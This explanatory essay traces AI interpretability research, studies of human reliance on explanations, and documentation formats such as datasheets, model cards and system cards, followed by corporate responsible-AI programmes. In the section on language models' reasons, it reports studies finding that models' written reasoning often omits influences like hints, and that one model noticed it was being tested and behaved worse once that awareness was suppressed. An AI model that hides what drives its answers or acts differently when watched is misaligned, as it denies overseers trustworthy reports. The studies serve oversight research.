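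Short models also leave less room for clerical mistakes. If clerks mistype 1 percent of the answers, a form with 130 answers has about a 73 percent chance of containing a mistake. Rudin thought the main obstacle to adopting readable models was commercial, since a company can't charge much for three rules that anyone can copy. She suggested that governments forbid opaque models for some high-stakes decisions wherever a readable model performs as well. As a milder alternative, she proposed requiring anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurate the readable ones are.

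A common defense of complex models is that some tasks need them. Lundberg and Lee started from the premise that the most accurate models for large modern datasets are often hard for even experts to interpret. Rudin called the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for tabular data with meaningful variables. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the performance of competing methods differed by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset. Being able to interpret the results helped the team find errors in the data, which led to much larger gains.

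COMPAS is a fairly weak test of this argument. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin thought people could have interpreted it if its owner had published it. Matching it with three rules therefore shows that keeping the model secret brought no gain in accuracy, but not whether three rules could match the best complex model. Rudin also cited better evidence from studies in which readable methods predicted reoffending about as well as standard machine-learning methods. She accepted that deep learning had greatly improved image recognition, and that some high-stakes task might require an opaque model, although she had not yet encountered such a task.

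Her case is strong for the loan model, where a bank could reasonably be required to prove that extra complexity improves its predictions. It applies much less to chatbots and translation programs, because nobody has found a short list of rules that can do either job well.

### Whether explanations improve decisions

Explanations have done best at helping people find faults in a model. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad image classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. It learned to call almost anything on snow a wolf. The researchers showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course, and ten of the students trusted it. After the students saw which parts of each picture LIME highlighted, only three still trusted it. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cause rose from 12 to 25. The study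 had no comparison group, so a second look at the pictures may account for part of the change, though probably not most of it.

A program that sorted newsgroup messages into Christian and atheist ones was right 94 percent of the time on messages held back for testing, but LIME showed that the program relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. On new web pages about religion, the program was right only 57 percent of the time.

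A loan officer has a harder job than these students because she must decide whether to believe a particular prediction. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four preregistered experiments on a similar task, with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model that used either two facts about each apartment or eight. Some could see the model's formula, while others saw only its predictions. Everyone got the same predictions for the same apartments, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the model was presented.

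In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-fact formula were best at guessing the model's predictions. But they followed it no more closely than people who saw the eight-fact model as a black box, even though everyone would have done better on average by accepting the predictions they were shown.

The researchers chose the last apartment, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms, to test whether people would correct the formula's mistake. The formula priced it far too high because it added $350,000 per bathroom. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not. The same thing happened when the researchers repeated the experiment with 750 new participants and lower prices.

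The researchers suspected that the numbers on the screen distracted people from the odd layout. In a third experiment, participants gave their own estimates before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. In the fourth, warning participants that the apartment was unusual had much the same effect. So the harm seems to depend on how and when a person sees the formula, and a bank could avoid some of it by first asking loan officers for their own view.

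The readable formula was still useful, since the researchers had designed the trap by reading the formula and noticing how much bathrooms added to the predicted price. An auditor with time to study a model can use the same information that overwhelms someone pricing one apartment after another.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found a flaw in earlier studies that seemed to show explanations help. In those studies the AI was much more accurate than the people. Explanations brought people closer to the AI's accuracy, but the AI would have done better on its own. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51 percent of the time on their own and about 75 percent with help, while the AI was right 87 percent of the time.

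Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally good. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school entrance test. Some saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted phrases or a short written argument. People with the AI's help did better than either people or the AI alone, but the explanations did not significantly increase this improvement.

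Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, which helped when it was right and hurt when it was wrong. The average hid these opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, people who saw an explanation for the AI's preferred answer corrected fewer of its mistakes. Book reviews were an exception, perhaps because the AI's errors there were easy to spot. The researchers also tried showing arguments for two answers whenever the AI was unsure. This made people less likely to follow it in those cases but did not significantly improve their overall accuracy.

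Later trials have mostly found the same pattern. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with an AI prediction, and then with a map of the parts of the scan that had influenced the prediction. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested people on a difficult task in the same three stages. The table gives the share of correct answers in each study and for the beer reviews from Bansal and colleagues.

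| Task | People alone | With the AI's answer | With an explanation as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer reviews | 82% | 89% | 88% |
| Brain scans | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| Difficult task, 2026 | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |

In the 2026 study, the explanations made people more confident but not more accurate. The researchers had told participants that the AI had been right about 76 percent of the time, and participants would have done much better by copying its answers. The study was small, since its published statistics imply about 27 participants, but earlier studies have had results in the same direction.

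The largest body of evidence is in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the results. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Whether the AI's answer came with an explanation made no significant difference.

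The benefit of combining people and AI did depend on which was more accurate alone. In a study of bird photographs, people got 81 percent right, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent. When the same researchers tested the detection of fake hotel reviews, people got 55 percent right, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 69 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, human review will catch fewer errors as models become better at the task than the people who check them.

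Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, thought this picture was too gloomy. They reexamined the same experiments and found that only 10 of the 74 papers had told participants in any condition whether each answer was right, so most participants had no way to learn when the AI was reliable. With explanations but no feedback of this kind, people and the AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). With both, they tended to do better (g = 0.30), but the range of plausible values (−0.18 to 0.48) included no benefit.

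None of the experiments varied the feedback while keeping everything else the same, so something else about those studies may explain the difference. The idea is plausible, but hard to apply to lending. A bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and it never learns whether someone it refused would have repaid.

### Who received the explanations

The experiments mostly tested people who use a model's output. The principles had also promised explanations to the people affected by it, but *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) found that these people seldom received any. The researchers interviewed about fifty people from some thirty organisations. Around twenty were data scientists who did not yet use explanation methods. The other thirty or so described how their organisations used these methods, and most of those organisations belonged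 to the Partnership on AI.

The most popular methods scored the importance of each input, and Shapley values were the most popular of these. Engineers read the results most often and used them to check a model before its release. Of the eight uses the researchers described in detail, five served engineers, three served loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators, and none served the people whose loans, insurance or posts were being judged.

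The interviews suggest several reasons for this. Explanations often disagreed with the judgment of experts, sometimes because the model had picked up a coincidence in the data, and organisations preferred to discover such problems privately. Some methods were too slow to run while a customer waited. Detailed explanations might also help an outsider reconstruct personal data from the model. Some organisations had never decided what they wanted explanations for. One scientist said that senior managers had strongly promoted explanations, and in some places they became a formality.

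About fifty interviews cannot show how common each use was across the industry, and practice may have changed since 2019. But the finding fits the experiments fairly well, because engineers were using explanations to look for faults, the task for which the methods had worked best. A person affected by a model's decision would probably get more from a counterfactual, but the only counterfactual among the eight uses, for a model about access to Medicare, also went to engineers.

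### The reasons that language models give

Anyone can use the easier method of asking a chatbot why it gave an answer. It will usually reply in clear prose, but the reply is more text from the same model, and nothing in how the model produces it guarantees that it matches the calculation behind the answer. The same doubt applies to the reasoning that many recent models write out before they answer.

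In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model's written reasoning mentions what influenced its answer. They asked models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. If a model switched to the hinted option, the hint had very probably influenced it, so its reasoning should have mentioned the hint. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 percent of such cases on average, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent.

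Written reasoning can still be informative. In August 2025, the evaluation group METR adapted the test so that a model could use the hint only by working through a complicated calculation. The reasoning then nearly always revealed that the model had used the hint. Apparently, a model can follow a simple suggestion without writing anything down but has to write out long calculations. Its written reasons are therefore more trustworthy for hard, multi-step problems than for a quick judgment such as rejecting a CV, where a bias could affect the decision without appearing in the text.

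Language models can also write explanations for people to use, and these carry the risk that Bansal and colleagues found. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that people relied more on an AI's predictions when a language model explained them. Much of the increase occurred when the prediction was wrong, and accuracy did not change meaningfully.

Researchers who want to check a model's stated reasons need other evidence of what happened inside it. Anthropic's interpretability team writes on its website, *Transformer Circuits Thread*, that nobody really knows how modern language models work internally, and that it wants to change this. In 2025 the team traced how one Claude model adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When the team asked the model how it had got the answer, its reply described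 carrying the 1, as taught in school. The model had presumably learned that description from human writing, separately from its own way of adding.

The team's later work on introspection was slightly more encouraging. In October 2025, Anthropic published evidence that models can sometimes report on their internal states. The researchers inserted the pattern for a concept into a model's internal activity and asked whether the model noticed anything unusual. The best model detected and named the concept about a fifth of the time, which is more often than chance would explain but still far from reliable.

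By then some researchers had begun to doubt that fully explaining a large model was a sensible goal. In a late 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, described moving his team towards problems whose solutions it could test on current models. One of his examples was Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose output during safety tests often included remarks that it was probably being tested. Anthropic's researchers found and suppressed internal patterns connected with the idea of being tested, and in some tests the model then behaved worse. They had learned something important about the test results while understanding only a small part of the model. But such work requires access to a model's internal activity, so someone rejected for a job or loan by a language model usually cannot use it to check the model's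 stated reasons.

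## Documenting data and models: datasheets, model cards and system cards, from 2018

LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals explain one decision at a time. A developer who wants to build a product on someone else's data or model first needs to know things like where the data came from, which people the model gets wrong and what its maker never tested. At the start of 2018, no standard way to record this information existed. Between March and October, three groups of researchers each proposed one, and all three borrowed from industries that already describe their products in a set form.

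### Datasheets for data

An engineer who buys a capacitor can look up its datasheet, which lists its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. The details matter because a small imperfection may be harmless in one circuit and ruin another. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, argued that data can spoil a machine-learning system in the same way, and that every dataset should come with a similar document. Their questions follow the life of a dataset:

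- **Motivation:** Who created the dataset, for what purpose, and who paid for it?
- **Composition:** What does each record represent? Is the dataset a representative sample of something larger? What errors or gaps does it have? Could someone identify the people in it?
- **Collection:** How and when did the creators get the data? Who did the work, and for what pay? Did the people concerned know about it and consent, and can they withdraw?
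- **Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling:** What did the creators change or remove, and did they keep the raw data?
- **Uses:** What have people used the dataset for, and what should nobody use it for?
- **Distribution:** Who can get the dataset, and under what licence?
- **Maintenance:** Who corrects mistakes, and how will users hear about the corrections?

Gebru and colleagues tested drafts with product teams at two large American technology companies. The teams tended to skip legal and ethical questions when these were grouped under one heading, so the researchers moved each question to the stage where it arose. On the advice of outside lawyers, they also replaced questions about whether a dataset complied with regulations with requests for the relevant facts. A datasheet therefore records whether people consented and leaves the reader to judge whether the collection was legal, which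 probably makes companies more willing to answer.

The researchers did not want software to fill in the answers, because they hoped the questions would make creators think before collecting anything. Answering by hand takes time, and *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) counts more than fifty questions in a datasheet. The paper includes full datasheets for the COMPAS data and two other popular datasets, but uses a much shorter form for the rest of the field, where it considers full datasheets unfeasible.

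Some questions may also have no answer. People who assemble a dataset from websites often cannot identify the authors or ask anyone for consent, and much of the text used to train language models comes from the web. The idea has still lasted. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) proposes a few extra questions on security, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) advises organisations to require a datasheet for every training dataset they admit to their registries.

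### What a developer can learn from a model card

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed a companion document of one or two pages for trained models. It has nine sections. The researchers filled them in for a program that detects smiles in photographs:

| Section | Contents of the smile detector's card |
|---|---|
| Model details | A neural network, version 1, by researchers at Google and the University of Toronto |
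| Intended use | Adding cartoon smiles, describing photos to blind people, finding smiling photos. Not for judging emotions |
| Factors | Age group and gender, as annotators judged them from appearance |
| Metrics | Four error rates, with margins of uncertainty |
| Evaluation data | The test portion of CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs |
| Training data | The training portion of CelebA |
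| Quantitative analyses | Error rates broken down by age and gender |
| Ethical considerations | The faces belong to public figures, and the card's authors inferred nothing new about them |
| Caveats and recommendations | No results by skin type, and only two genders. A better test set would also record camera and lighting |

The breakdown by group is the most important part. Suppose a company wants the detector to trigger a photo booth's camera. If the detector misses a smile, the customer has to wait, and if it reports a smile that isn't there, the booth takes a bad picture. The figures below are invented.

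| | Younger women | Older men |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Actually smiling | 600 | 300 |
| Smiles missed | 30 of 600 (5%) | 30 of 300 (10%) |
| False alarms | 20 of 400 (5%) | 70 of 700 (10%) |
| Share of detected "smiles" that are wrong | 20 of 590 (3%) | 70 of 340 (21%) |

Across both groups, 90 of the 930 detected smiles are wrong, or about 10 percent. A developer who saw only that figure would not expect one in five automatic pictures of older men to be a mistake. Much of the gap arises because fewer of the older men are smiling, the same base-rate effect that was behind the dispute between ProPublica and Northpointe. In the real card, too, wrong detections were much more common for older men than for other groups, and the detector missed more smiles among men in general. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that the model might not suit a varied public and would work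 best where finding smiles matters more than ruling them out, as when an app picks out "fun moments".

A model card should also report results for combinations of characteristics, such as race and sex. Mitchell and colleagues illustrate why with a lawsuit. In 1976 Emma DeGraffenreid and others accused General Motors of refusing to hire Black women. The court rejected the claim, noting that the company hired women as secretaries and Black people in its factories. But the secretaries were white, and the Black factory workers were men. Separate figures for women and for Black people would have hidden the lack of Black women.

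A second example covers Perspective, a service that scores online comments for toxicity. Its first version did badly on sentences containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", while its fifth treated groups more evenly. The new version's card would mislead a developer using the old version, so each release needs its own card. Although Perspective's training data is proprietary, the card defines "toxic" and describes the data in outline as comments from online forums such as Wikipedia and the New York Times, with crowdsourced labels.

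Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a card is only as reliable as the people who write it, and doubted that any standard format could soon prevent misleading cards. They hoped people affected by a model would use its card to seek a remedy. That seems optimistic, since a rejected job applicant rarely knows which model scored her. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) repeats a concern that the cards serve practitioners and regulators better than the people the models affect.

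### IBM's FactSheets

*FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018) proposed documenting the finished service instead of the model. A speech translation service, for example, may combine one model that recognises speech, another that translates it and a third that speaks the result. Each model could pass its own tests while the combination fails. The customer may also be an ordinary software developer who cannot judge the individual models.

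The form resembles a supplier's declaration of conformity, in which a manufacturer states in writing that its product meets a standard, often based on its own tests. The form's five parts cover purpose, basic performance, safety (including fairness and explainability), security, and lineage, which is the record of the data, versions and retraining behind the service. The supplier answers questions such as which datasets it tested the service on, whether it checked them for bias, and how it expects the service to perform on unfamiliar data.

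IBM's proposal went further than the others in two ways. Suppliers could add test results to a FactSheet but never remove them, and any change to the service would require a new version. The researchers also thought suppliers should not choose their own measures and test conditions, because they might pick flattering ones. But most of these qualities had no standard tests, and FactSheets were to be voluntary at first. The researchers expected customers to favour suppliers who published them, and thought outside certification would probably come only for the riskiest services.

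### An audit that leaves a trail of documents

A datasheet or model card does not require anyone to act on what it contains. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) made the documents part of an internal audit, which a company's own staff carry out before a product's launch. The researchers, most of them at Google, applied the procedure to two imaginary projects, a photo booth with a smile detector and a tool for screening reports of child abuse.

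1. **Scoping.** The auditors ask what the product is for and whom it might harm. They write an ethical review of the intended use and a social impact assessment. The product team supplies its plans and the principles it has promised to follow.
2. **Mapping.** The auditors work out who built each part and interview them. They leave a map of the people involved, a diagram of the system and a report on the interviews. They also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a method from safety engineering that lists how a product could fail and what would follow. The photo booth might exclude autistic people who smile differently. The screening tool might separate a family needlessly or leave a child in danger.
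3. **Artifact collection.** The auditors gather the datasheets, model cards and design records and tick them off on a checklist. If a document is missing, they can have the team write it or write it themselves. The datasheet for the photo booth shows that only about 22 percent of the faces in CelebA belong to people over 46, which may help explain the errors on older men.
4. **Testing.** The auditors try to make the system fail, using inputs they chose from the list of possible failures. They leave the test results and a chart that ranks each risk by likelihood and severity.
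5. **Reflection.** The auditors and engineers agree on a plan to reduce the risks. The auditors then collect everything in a design history file, which American law already requires for medical devices, and write a summary report. The photo booth goes ahead after retraining on more varied faces, with the automatic trigger off unless a customer turns it on. The company may delay or cancel the screening tool.

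Internal auditors can inspect training data and unfinished models, whereas *Gender Shades* could only test finished products by submitting photographs to them. Internal auditors can also stop a harmful product before anyone uses it. But they work for the company they are auditing, and Raji and colleagues warned that an audit could turn into reputation management. The procedure also does not determine how large a difference between groups is acceptable. Both clients were imaginary, so the paper is not evidence that a real company would give up a profitable contract on its auditors' advice. The auditors report mainly to colleagues, so the public learns only what the company decides to publish.

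### What people fill in and what they leave out

Model cards spread widely through Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, examined the 74,970 models on the site in October 2022. Only 32,111 of them, or 43 percent, had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5 percent of downloads. The researchers searched the cards for keywords to see which sections each one contained:

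| Section | All cards | 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers usually described how they had trained a model but seldom described its limitations or test results, which downstream developers need more. Evaluation sections tended to give one result for a whole test set, without the breakdown by group that Mitchell and colleagues had wanted. Liang and colleagues also found that most sections, apart from training and environmental impact, were becoming less common over time.

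About 85 percent of the environmental sections came from tools that estimate a model's carbon emissions and write the text automatically. Automation evidently helps with facts that a program can measure. It would help less with the kind of question Gebru and colleagues wanted people to think about, such as who might misuse a model.

To test whether a card affects a model's popularity, a Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards, which took about 40 minutes each, for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. The researchers compared the models' weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the cards were added, using 92 similar models that got no new card as a comparison group. Downloads rose by 2.2 percent for the first batch of 26 models, about the same as in the comparison group. They rose by 29 percent for the 16 models that received cards in the second week, with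 an uncertainty range of 10.6 to 47.5 percent.

Liang and colleagues suggested that the Thanksgiving holiday had hidden the effect in the first batch. This explanation is not very convincing, because the holiday fell within three weeks of both uploads. The experiment did not settle whether a card attracts users, and it did not test whether people use a model more sensibly after reading one. It does suggest that writing a card takes little time. Measuring a model's errors for each group takes much longer, which may be why so few cards report them.

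The Hugging Face figures are four years old, and the number of models on the site was then doubling every 22 weeks, so the proportions may have changed. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) counts more than 2,000 academic citations each for datasheets and model cards. These counts show researchers' interest in the formats, but not how well developers complete them.

### From model card to system card

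A short card is enough for a model with one task, such as a smile detector, but a chatbot can perform thousands of tasks. Its behaviour also depends partly on the instructions, filters and tools that its developer adds around the model. In March 2023, OpenAI called its report on GPT-4's risks and safeguards a system card, and other companies adopted the name. The case for documenting the whole system resembles IBM's argument for documenting services.

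These documents have become much longer, though unevenly. In his review *Claude Opus 4.5*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called Anthropic's 2025 card for the model "a 150 page book" and contrasted it with Google's brief overview for Gemini 3 Pro. He complained that both companies mentioned tests without giving the results, though Google did so more often. In *GPT 5.5*, he called OpenAI's card for that model "stingy" compared with Anthropic's.

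Companies also revise the cards after publication. The first version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5 wrongly stated that the company had trained the model only on the public training questions of ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning test. Anthropic had also trained it on public test questions, although the published score came from a separate set that it had not trained on. A list of changes at the front of the card records the correction. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 has a similar list, which includes a corrected score and narrower wording for a commitment about future models. IBM's rule would have kept the old entries in place, but a complete, dated list of changes serves much the same purpose.

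### One card in detail: Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, opens by summarizing the company's pre-release tests. Much of it concerns catastrophic risks, which the 2018 formats hardly considered. Anthropic treats the model as having capabilities relevant to making known chemical and biological weapons, but not new ones. It judges that the model is still far from replacing the company's researchers, and that the risk of catastrophic harm from a misaligned model, one that pursues the wrong aims, is low. The card refers readers to a separate risk report from August for the reasoning behind that last judgment.

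The summary includes unflattering results, such as Opus 5.5 doing worse than its predecessor in long conversations on requests involving surveillance and influence operations. The card also covers the model's behaviour as an agent, a program that carries out tasks by operating other software. Of the models compared, it helped with legitimate security work most often but refused malicious requests least often. Anthropic ran these agent tests without the extra safeguards that protect its products, so the results describe the model more than the service customers use. By contrast, the launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), emphasised that the model had the best scores to date on the company's alignment test, though it said the model still had limits.

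The summary of these safeguard and agent tests has two main gaps for a downstream developer. It ranks Opus 5.5 against other Claude models but gives no failure rates, so it cannot help a customer choose between Anthropic and Google. It also covers bias mostly in a general statement that results on several subjects, including bias, were broadly comparable with the previous model's. A company building a hiring screener could not tell from this whether the model scores women's applications lower than men's.

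The outside testing was also narrow. According to the card, external tests were consistent with Anthropic's conclusion about the model's ability to do AI research. METR (2026) ran one of these evaluations without payment, using five tasks over ten business days of access. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, although METR approved the final text. METR did not assess the model's alignment or check whether Anthropic had complied with its own risk thresholds. Its work therefore gives some support to the conclusion about AI research but none to the claim that the risk from misalignment is low.

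### Why the cards are hard to compare

Companies could make their cards comparable by reporting results on the same tests. They often do this with tests of ability but rarely with tests of responsible AI, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI. The report checked which results the developers of seven leading models had reported on nine shared tests of ability, such as mathematics and programming, and nine of responsible AI, such as bias, factual accuracy and resistance to misuse.

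| Model | Ability tests reported, of 9 | Responsible-AI tests reported, of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 8 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 | 8 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3 | 0 |
| Mistral 3 Large | 3 | 1 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0 | 0 |

Developers reported 36 of 63 possible results on ability and 5 of 63 on responsible AI. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all since released newer models, so the table covers a slightly earlier generation.

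Stanford HAI cautions that an empty cell does not mean a company ignored the subject, because developers run many tests of their own. Some developers may have good reasons to prefer their own. The bias test on the list dates from 2021, and a company might learn more from a newer or harder one. Fairness also depends on the use, so a measure that suits a hiring tool may be wrong for medical diagnosis. These reasons apply less to testing how easily a user can trick a model into giving dangerous help, where a common test would make sense for most chatbots.

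Each supplier still chooses most of its own measures of responsibility, as IBM's researchers had feared. A company that wants the fairest model for screening job applicants would have to test each model it is considering itself, using applications like the ones it expects to receive.

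## Responsible AI inside companies, from 2018

Companies need staff to fill in model cards and people with the authority to act on what the cards reveal, but few employed people for either task in 2018. The largest technology firms have since created offices, review procedures and internal rules for this work, and several have also dismissed some of the specialists they hired.

### Microsoft's offices and rules

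Microsoft is easier to study than most companies because it has published a yearly account of its procedures since 2024. When it adopted six AI principles in 2018, Microsoft called accountability "the bedrock for everything else". In 2019 it set up an Office of Responsible AI to write internal rules and oversee reviews. The first version of those rules, the Responsible AI Standard, also dates from 2019.

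The Standard turns the principles into tasks for product teams. The 2022 version, which Microsoft made public, set 17 goals. Early in a project, a team had to complete an impact assessment describing the people the system would affect and how it might harm them. Teams whose software helped allocate loans or jobs had to look for differences in outcome between demographic groups and reduce them. With this release, Microsoft also announced that it would withdraw face-analysis features that guessed a person's emotions, age and gender. *Gender Shades*, an outside study, had tested and criticized the gender feature.

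Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes a thorough rewrite of the Standard, to which more than 80 employees from over 30 teams contributed. The new version has a chapter on AI that Microsoft develops and, for the first time, one on other companies' AI that it deploys. Some requirements apply to every model, platform or application, and others only in particular situations, such as when a chatbot remembers a user from one personal conversation to the next. Microsoft can therefore add rules for a new kind of AI without rewriting the rest.

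In each product group, employees known as responsible AI champions help colleagues apply the Standard. Vice-presidents from every part of the business sit on a Responsible AI Council, which meets quarterly under Brad Smith, the company's president, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer. The programme's leaders report regularly to a board committee.

### The path of a sensitive use through review

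Suppose a bank asks Microsoft to build a tool that uses a language model to read loan applications and recommend which ones to refuse. Microsoft has a special procedure, called Sensitive Uses, for high-impact systems like this one. The tool would go through roughly these steps:

1. The team answers a short set of factual questions, and software uses the answers to list the requirements that apply.
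2. The team checks the tool against three triggers for a Sensitive Uses review. These are a consequential effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities, a risk of significant physical or psychological injury, and a threat to human rights. Foreseeable misuse counts as well as intended use. The loan tool meets the first trigger.
3. The Office of Responsible AI advises the engineers and the staff who work with the bank.
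4. The team identifies the risks, measures them and adds safeguards. For high-impact systems, central specialists run tests of their own, and a "red team" may attack the system to find weaknesses.
5. Before release, reviewers check that the team has dealt with the risks. Afterwards the company monitors the tool and investigates incidents.

Between July 2025 and June 2026, Microsoft teams submitted more than 450 cases to the Sensitive Uses programme, almost a quarter of the roughly 1,900 it has handled since 2019. Nearly 30 percent were custom systems for particular customers, and a tenth of those, or about 13 cases, were for financial services. Teams also submitted nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features for a more general review. Microsoft is inconsistent about how many cases involved AI agents. It says in two places that about 30 percent of the Sensitive Uses cases did, and in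 another that about 30 percent of the general ones did.

The figures for the Sensitive Uses programme cover submissions but not how often reviewers refused a project or made a team change it. A few decisions are public. In 2019 Smith said that Microsoft had turned down a California police agency that wanted face recognition in officers' cars and body cameras. The 2026 report also describes changes to an image generator before its release. Testers noticed that a request for "people jumping on a trampoline" could produce pictures of children, even though the user had not asked for children. The team made its filter stricter, accepting that it would also block some harmless pictures.

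Outside firms and government institutes test some of Microsoft's systems, mostly for security weaknesses and dangerous capabilities. But Microsoft's own staff decide whether to sell the loan tool. In Cranefield and Oren's sense, the engineers are accountable to the company, which can stop their project. The published figures do much less to make the company accountable to a refused applicant.

### A code of conduct for the models

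In September 2026 Microsoft proposed rules for the conduct of its AI models as well as the people who build them. Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026) is a draft for public consultation that covers the models the company develops itself. According to Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026), the draft took five to six months to prepare, and Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, described it as a constitution of sorts. The models must never resist correction or shutdown, must communicate in ways that people can understand, and must treat any breach of the code as a failure. The last rule is meant to address the worry that an AI system may go to dangerous lengths to finish a task. Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026) reports that the draft is 37 pages long and that Microsoft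 intends it to guide model development from 2027.

Microsoft can question or dismiss an employee who breaks the Standard. It has to enforce the new code through training, which makes a model more likely to follow a rule but does not guarantee it, and then through testing. The code also demands understandable communication from the model, whereas most earlier transparency principles asked organisations to explain their systems. Whether a model meets this demand will be hard to check, because experiments such as Anthropic's test with hints show that a model's clearly written reasons can leave out what influenced its answer.

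### Google's reviews and the dismissal of two critics

Google built a similar structure after publishing its principles in 2018. A central Responsible Innovation team checked products and proposed deals against the principles, and senior executives decided the hardest cases. Google gave up some business as a result. In December 2018 it said it would not sell general-purpose face recognition until it had worked through the technical and policy questions. In 2020 its cloud division turned down a financial firm that wanted help deciding whom to lend to, because the system might have repeated past racial and gender bias. Google's reviewers, too, were employees, and the public learned of their decisions only occasionally. In early 2024 the company broke up the central team and moved most of its members to the department that handles abuse of Google's products, saying this would strengthen their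 work.

Google also paid researchers to study the harms of AI. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who had led the work on datasheets and model cards, ran its Ethical AI team. In 2020 they and several colleagues wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper on the risks of large language models. Among other things, it argued that developers were collecting more text than they could document. Google told the authors to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names. Gebru asked who had objected and on what grounds, and wrote that she would arrange a date to leave if Google would not meet her conditions. In early December Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru denied resigning and said Google had fired her.

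Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, wrote that the authors had allowed one day for a review that required two weeks. Members of Gebru's team said that reviewers often approved papers at short notice. Dean also said the paper ignored newer work on making language models more efficient and less biased. A manager objected to an email in which Gebru had told colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because they made no difference. Nearly 2,700 Google employees and more than 4,000 other people signed a letter that described the company's treatment of the paper as research censorship. The chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised for the doubts that Gebru's departure had raised among employees and promised to examine how the company had handled it.

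Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021. She had criticised its treatment of Gebru and had been searching her work email for evidence of discrimination. Google said she had broken its code of conduct and security policies by taking confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company.

Google may have been right about the deadline, but the paper criticised a technology that mattered to the company's business, and Google alone decided, on the advice of reviewers it would not identify, whether its employees could put their names to it. Earlier in 2020, Gebru and Mitchell had helped write the internal audit procedure in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, which works only if employees can safely report bad news. After the two dismissals, an auditor at Google had good reason to be careful about reporting it.

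### The teams that other companies cut

Between 2022 and 2023 three other companies closed or broke up teams that worked on the ethics of their products.

| Team | What happened | The company's account |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, Responsible Innovation | Meta disbanded the team of about two dozen in September 2022 | Most members would do similar work elsewhere in the company |
| Twitter, Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability | Twitter laid off nearly everyone in November 2022, a week after Elon Musk bought the company | Musk said of the layoffs in general that Twitter was losing over $4 million a day |
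| Microsoft, Ethics and Society | Microsoft laid off the last members, about seven people, in March 2023. The team had about 30 in 2020 | It had added staff in product teams and the Office of Responsible AI |
| Meta, Responsible AI | Meta split up the team in November 2023 and moved most members to generative AI | The change would bring them closer to its products |

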